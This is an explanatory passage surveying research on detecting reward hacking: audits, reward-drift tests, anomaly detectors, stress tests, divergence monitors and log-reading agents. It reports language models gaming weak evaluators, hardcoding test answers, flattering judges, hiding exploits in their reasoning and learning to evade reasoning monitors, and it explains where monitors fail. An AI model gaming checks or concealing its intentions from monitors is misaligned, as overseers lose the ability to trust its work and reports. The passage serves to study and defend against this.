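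Proposition 4.1 compares two possible truths. In one, every accepted response is correct, so c = R. In the other, c = c₁, and the model has a positive probability of giving wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The proposition states that

distribution of L_t when c = R is the same as distribution of L_t when c = c₁

so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two.

The proof follows two training runs, one under each truth, with the same random choices:

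1. Both runs start with the same model and an identical record.
2. If the records are identical up to some step, both runs select the same prompt and the model gives the same response.
3. The verifier is the same program in both runs, so it returns the same verdict.
4. Training makes the same update and adds the same entry to both records, which therefore remain identical at the next step.

By induction, the records are identical throughout, so a monitor that reads them gives the same output in both runs. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the first run, and if it doesn't, it misses the wrong answers in the second. Averaged over the random choices, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, so any score computed from the record would have an AUROC of 0.5 for telling the two cases apart.

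The reasoning is the same as for the slow robot and the faulty speedometer, but here the hidden fact is whether an answer is correct. Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong isn't enough to identify them. Moya and colleagues prove this by swapping the "correct" and "wrong" labels on all accepted answers, which leaves the record unchanged. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers.

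The result shows that no monitor is guaranteed to succeed under every truth that fits the verdicts, but a monitor may still succeed in a particular case. Knowledge of the task can also exclude some of those truths. The record contains the full text of each answer, so a reader who knows arithmetic can find a wrong sum that the verifier accepted. In the warehouse, images of rocking help only if someone knows that rocking isn't part of a proper delivery.

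The result also doesn't cover fresh audits, in which someone determines whether particular accepted answers are correct. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, checking 59 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. The same calculation applies to counting parcels after 59 randomly chosen deliveries.

Moya and colleagues tested audits on a small language model that had to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those digits. Ordinary training raised the acceptance rate on test prompts to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. When the researchers audited about a quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of test answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised accuracy only to 97.2%.

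The conditions favoured a clear result because the researchers had first trained the model on examples that included accepted errors, and the audits were always accurate. Audits also have to continue as the model changes. Moya and colleagues warn that a correction that reduces errors at one stage of training can later become less effective or even increase them.

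## Experiments on detecting faulty and exploited rewards

Audits can reveal exploited rewards, but people have to keep carrying them out. Researchers have therefore tested signals that are easier to collect: the stream of rewards, the agent's behaviour, a second measure of success, and the logs of a training run. How well each signal works depends largely on how much information it contains about the true objective.

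### Falling rewards

A monitor can check whether an agent's rewards have fallen. Greenberg and Mannor (2020) derived a statistical test for this in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The test needs no model of the environment and no access to the agent's program.

Standard tests suit rewards poorly, because the rewards within a run depend on one another and vary more at some steps than at others. Suppose, for example, that each warehouse run has two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both by 1. Their sum falls by 2 but has a standard deviation of about 10, so the fault shifts it by only 0.2 standard deviations. If the monitor divides each reward by its variance before adding them, the shift is 1.0 standard deviations. A test on the plain sum would need about 25 times as many runs for the same evidence. In control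 problems with altered environments, Greenberg and Mannor's test was more powerful than standard ones, often by orders of magnitude.

A monitor also has to repeat its test as new runs come in, and each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. Greenberg and Mannor control the false-alarm rate with a bootstrap, which resamples recorded data to estimate how extreme the results get by chance.

The main safety drawback, as with Farid and colleagues' monitor, is that the alarm may come only after the harm. Suppose the robot's reward per run averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the average drops to 95 on a wet floor. A monitor that raises the alarm only when the average is three standard errors below 100 needs 36 runs. If the robot breaks its speed limit once per run, it does so 36 times before the alarm.

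A more powerful test detects problems sooner, but it can't help much when the reward hardly changes, as when small sensor errors pushed Liu and colleagues' simulated car past its safety limit. Exploits are even harder for such a test to detect because they raise the reward, so the robot that rocks in front of the scanner would look like an improvement.

### Jumps and odd patterns

Other monitors look for rewards that are unusually high or low. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested six detectors on agents in 15 environments, including Atari games, grids and simulated bodies. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, of which 21.3% contained an exploit.

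The detector for reward tampering is an isolation forest, a method DEXTER also uses. Its inputs are ten statistics of an episode's rewards, including their mean, variance and trend, the largest jump, and the number of changes greater than three standard deviations. It flags an episode whose score exceeds the 90th percentile of the training scores. It would therefore flag about one in ten new episodes that resemble the training data, even if nothing were wrong.

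The table shows what each detector examines. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of exploits caught. The last column gives the combined system's F1 score without that detector, compared with 0.800 with all six.

| Target | Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopholes in the stated reward | Ratio of stated reward to true performance | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.758 |
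| Poor substitutes for the true goal | Correlation between stated reward and true performance | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.759 |
| Behaviour that departs from the goal | Unusual sequences of three actions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.787 |
| Bugs in the environment | Extreme scores | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.789 |
| Reward tampering | Ten statistics of the rewards | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.792 |
| Interference with the reward program | Checksums and system calls | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.796 |

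The two detectors that contribute most both use a measure of true performance, which the researchers defined separately for each environment. The isolation forest, which uses only the rewards, had the lowest precision and recall. The detector for interference with the reward program did better by checking the program. The comparison is rough because the categories contain different exploits, but it suggests that evidence from outside the reward stream improves detection.

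Three general-purpose anomaly detectors had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.70. These detectors don't appear to have received the measure of true performance, so part of the combined system's advantage probably comes from better information. Oddly, a random forest trained on the experts' labels scored only 0.60, below the methods that had no exploit labels.

Overall, the system had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. Those figures imply a false alarm in about 6% of clean episodes. If exploits occurred in 1% of episodes instead of 21.3%, only about 12% of the system's alarms would be correct. The system detected exploits an average of 12.3 episodes after they began.

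Shihab and colleagues analysed another 13,091 episodes that had no expert labels, and counted an exploit wherever at least three of the six detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this labelling is circular and leave those episodes out of their accuracy figures.

### Evaluator Stress Tests

In January 2026, the same team gave the paper a new title and a different central method. The current version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), presents a test that makes controlled changes to an agent's work and measures how the score responds. Some changes affect only things that shouldn't matter, such as formatting or a bug in the simulated physics, while others affect the content. The method also checks that each change has the meaning the tester intended.

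Suppose a language model judging an essay gives it 8 points out of 10. Adding headings raises the score to 9, while deleting a key step of the argument lowers it only to 7.9. The headings changed the score ten times as much as the deletion did, so a rising score is weak evidence of better essays. In the warehouse, staff could push one parcel past the scanner ten times, which would raise the reward to 10 with only one parcel delivered.

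The current version reports results in two areas:

| | Reinforcement-learning agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | 2,156 | 1,200 |
| Precision | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| Recall | 81.7% | 78.6% |
| Effect of acting on the alarms | 54.6% less exploitation | Human win rate up by 8.3 points |

For language models, it also reports warning signs that appear before quality declines. Tracking the correlation between the stated and true reward worked in both areas without adjustment, but the controlled changes had to be redesigned for each one.

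The reinforcement-learning figures are identical to those in the 2025 version, which obtained them from the six detectors and described no stress test. It is therefore unclear how much the stress test contributes to them. The language-model figures are new and are better evidence for the method, although at 74.2% precision about one alarm in four is false.

A stress test also depends on someone knowing which changes should matter, so it could miss an exploit that relies on a feature nobody has thought to vary. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, lists the test's scope as surface features such as formatting and length.

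### Behaviour compared with a trusted policy

A monitor can also ignore the reward and examine what the agent does. In 2022, Pan and colleagues saw true reward drop suddenly as some agents became more capable, and they proposed treating the detection of such changes as an anomaly detection task. The detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must decide whether the unknown policy is exploiting a misspecified reward. Their benchmark for this task is Polynomaly.

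Their detectors measure how far the two policies' action probabilities differ. One common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between distributions P and Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose that at the scanner, the trusted robot drives on with probability 0.95 and reverses with probability 0.05, while the new robot does each with probability 0.5. The divergence at that step is about 0.21. If the robots behave identically on the other 99 steps of a run, the average over all 100 steps is only 0.002, so a monitor that averages over the whole run could miss the extra reversing.

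The method can also wrongly flag a robot that has found a legitimate shortcut, because that robot differs from the trusted policy too. A more capable agent is likely to find more of these shortcuts, so the method works best when the trusted policy is about as capable as the new one, and such a policy may not exist.

Developers of language models use a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model in training and an earlier version. Wang and colleagues point out that it treats all changes in the model's output alike, whatever their meaning. Suppose the earlier model ended 1% of its answers with a sentence that flatters the judge, and the new model always does. If nothing else changes, the divergence per answer is ln 100, or about 4.6. Small improvements that add 0.02 to the divergence at each of 500 words add 10 in total, so they would raise the monitor's reading more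 than the flattery would.

Later work mostly analysed the meaning of behaviour instead of action probabilities. The survey describes a method that shows a language model a group of runs, some honest and some possibly exploited, and asks it to find the odd ones. Comparing runs reveals exploits that the same approach misses when it examines each run alone. Other methods read a model's written reasoning or its internal activity. Monitoring written reasoning detected exploits better than monitoring actions alone, but when developers used the monitor's verdicts in training, models learned to hide their intentions while still exploiting the reward.

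### Two measures of success

A second measure of success may reveal that an agent is exploiting the first, but only if the exploit doesn't affect both. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues studied the harder case where it does. They built four datasets of texts, each text accompanied by several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. When all the measurements are positive, the detector has to determine whether the outcome occurred or tampering made them positive, so it can't rely on disagreements between them. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left clear room for improvement.

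In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on 1,461 programming problems. A weak evaluator ran each submission in a standard testing program, which the submitted files could interfere with. A strict evaluator, designed to resist the exploits under study, ran the solution separately and compared its outputs with the correct ones. Only the weak evaluator's result counted towards the training reward.

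In one set of experiments, the instructions described the weak evaluator's flaws. The share of submissions that passed the weak evaluator rose during training, while the share that passed the strict evaluator stayed near zero. A monitor with access only to the reward would have recorded steady progress. Instructions not to exploit the flaws delayed and reduced exploitation but did not prevent it.

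Hu and colleagues don't treat disagreement alone as proof, because the strict evaluator can fail a submission for unrelated reasons. Finding a known exploit in the code isn't proof either, since that part of the program may never run, or the solution may be correct without it. They count a confirmed exploit only if all three conditions hold:

| Weak evaluator | Strict evaluator | Known exploit in the code | Confirmed exploit? |
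|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| Pass | Fail | No | No; it may be an unknown exploit or an error by the strict evaluator |
| Pass | Pass | Yes | No; the solution may be correct anyway |
| Pass | Pass | No | No |

To look for false positives, the team inspected 400 random confirmed cases by hand, 200 for each of two of the three known exploits. All 400 were real, so the share of false positives is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, at least for submissions like those in the sample.

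The audit covered only submissions that the rule flagged, so it doesn't show how many exploits the rule missed. The rule certainly missed some. After one form of training, two of the models passed the strict evaluator on some problems mainly by writing the expected answers for the test cases into their programs. The strict evaluator shared this weakness with the measure it was checking because both used the same test cases, so both passed these programs.

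The second measure should also be taken without reference to the first one's result. Hu and colleagues had language models review submissions and accept or reject them. The reviewers rejected most exploits, but most reviewers accepted more exploits when they could see that the weak evaluator had passed the submission. Even the reviewers that accepted almost no exploits rejected some genuine solutions.

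The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal their exploits. The team used another language model to check the reasoning that accompanied confirmed exploits. After training with instructions that did not mention exploits, the reasoning hid or disguised the exploit in about 30% of cases for two models and in nearly all cases for the other two.

Comparing an agent with its peers can also fail if an exploit has spread through the group, because a monitor that learned what is normal from that group could treat the exploit as ordinary work. When Claude Opus 4.7 saw ten passing submissions from an exploiting agent on other problems, 84.9% of its own submissions contained confirmed exploits, compared with 0.4% of GPT-5.5's.

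### The onset of exploitation in training logs

In language-model training, developers often know neither the true quality of an answer nor the moment at which exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a test system called CHERRL in which they control both. A language model judges answers against a written list of criteria, and the researchers add a known bias:

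training reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features are particular words, a reassuring tone, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The clean score can have biases of its own, so it is a reference for quality and not a perfect measure.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The damage also appeared in separate tests. On health questions, the original model scored 42.8, compared with 47.4 after training without an added bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias.

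The team dates the onset to the first step at which two smoothed signals both pass their thresholds. The signals are the average gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. Each biased answer receives an extra 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means that about 20% of answers receive the bonus. The team tries 12 pairs of thresholds and uses the most common result as the reference onset. The earliest and latest results form an interval around it.

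The detector is a language-model agent that reads the training log after the run. It is given the prompts, answers, training rewards and judging criteria, but not the clean score or the bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes an exploit, measures how often it occurs, and narrows down when the exploit began. The table compares the better of the detector's two versions with a simpler monitor that examines answers and written reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps, looking at each step separately. The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, where 1 means no association.

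| Task and bias | Odds ratio | Reference onset (interval) | Log-reading agent | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alarm |
| Health, words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alarm |
| Instructions, words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alarm |
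| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The log-reading agent's errors total 120 steps over the six runs, compared with at least 964 for guessing the same step for every run. A general-purpose coding agent built on the same language model had a total of 198, so the specialized procedure seems to help. The step-by-step monitor missed three runs and raised one alarm 146 steps early. Giving the monitor the training reward did not improve its results.

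A single answer that ends with a reassuring phrase looks normal. The exploit shows only when such endings become more common, much as correlated sensor noise shows only over several readings.

Exploitation tended to start later when the odds ratio was lower. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature early if it often accompanies good answers. This would make early exploits hard to recognize, because the feature and real quality increase together at first. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

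These results don't show that the agent could give a timely warning. It reads the complete log, so it can use answers from step 500 to recognize what began at step 68. A live monitor would not have those later answers, and in five of the six runs the exploit became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of its onset. The comparison also includes only runs with exploitation, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The two runs in which the model ignored the bias could be used to start measuring one. Real judges have several biases at once, a case the team leaves to future work.

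### Classical anomaly detection and large models

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that classical anomaly detection is "inherently insufficient" for detecting reward hacking in modern language models. By "classical" they mean methods based on how often an agent visits each state or on fixed constraints. They reason that exploits have moved from visible oddities to strategies that a model has internalized and may conceal, so detectors need to analyze meaning and hidden states.

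The experiments support the first half of this argument. Rising rewards concealed the exploits of Hu and colleagues' models, and the models often did not mention these exploits in their written reasoning. Visit counts would help little with text, since almost every long answer is new.

The case for hidden states is weaker, because CHERRL's log-reading agent found all six exploits from text and scores alone. Much of its work was ordinary statistics, such as counting a phrase at different steps and looking for a change, but a language model chose what to count. Several of the internal methods that the survey recommends are also anomaly detectors. One looks for outliers in a reward model's internal representation, and another looks for a sharp drop in the size of the final-layer activations of the model being trained. These methods differ from the classical ones mainly in the features they measure.

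Hidden states also don't remove the need for independent evidence. The impossibility proof by Moya and colleagues covers monitors that can see the model's parameters. Anyone with the parameters and the prompts can recompute the hidden states, so the proof also covers monitors that read them. Such a monitor still needs labelled examples of exploits, or some other evidence of which answers are correct.
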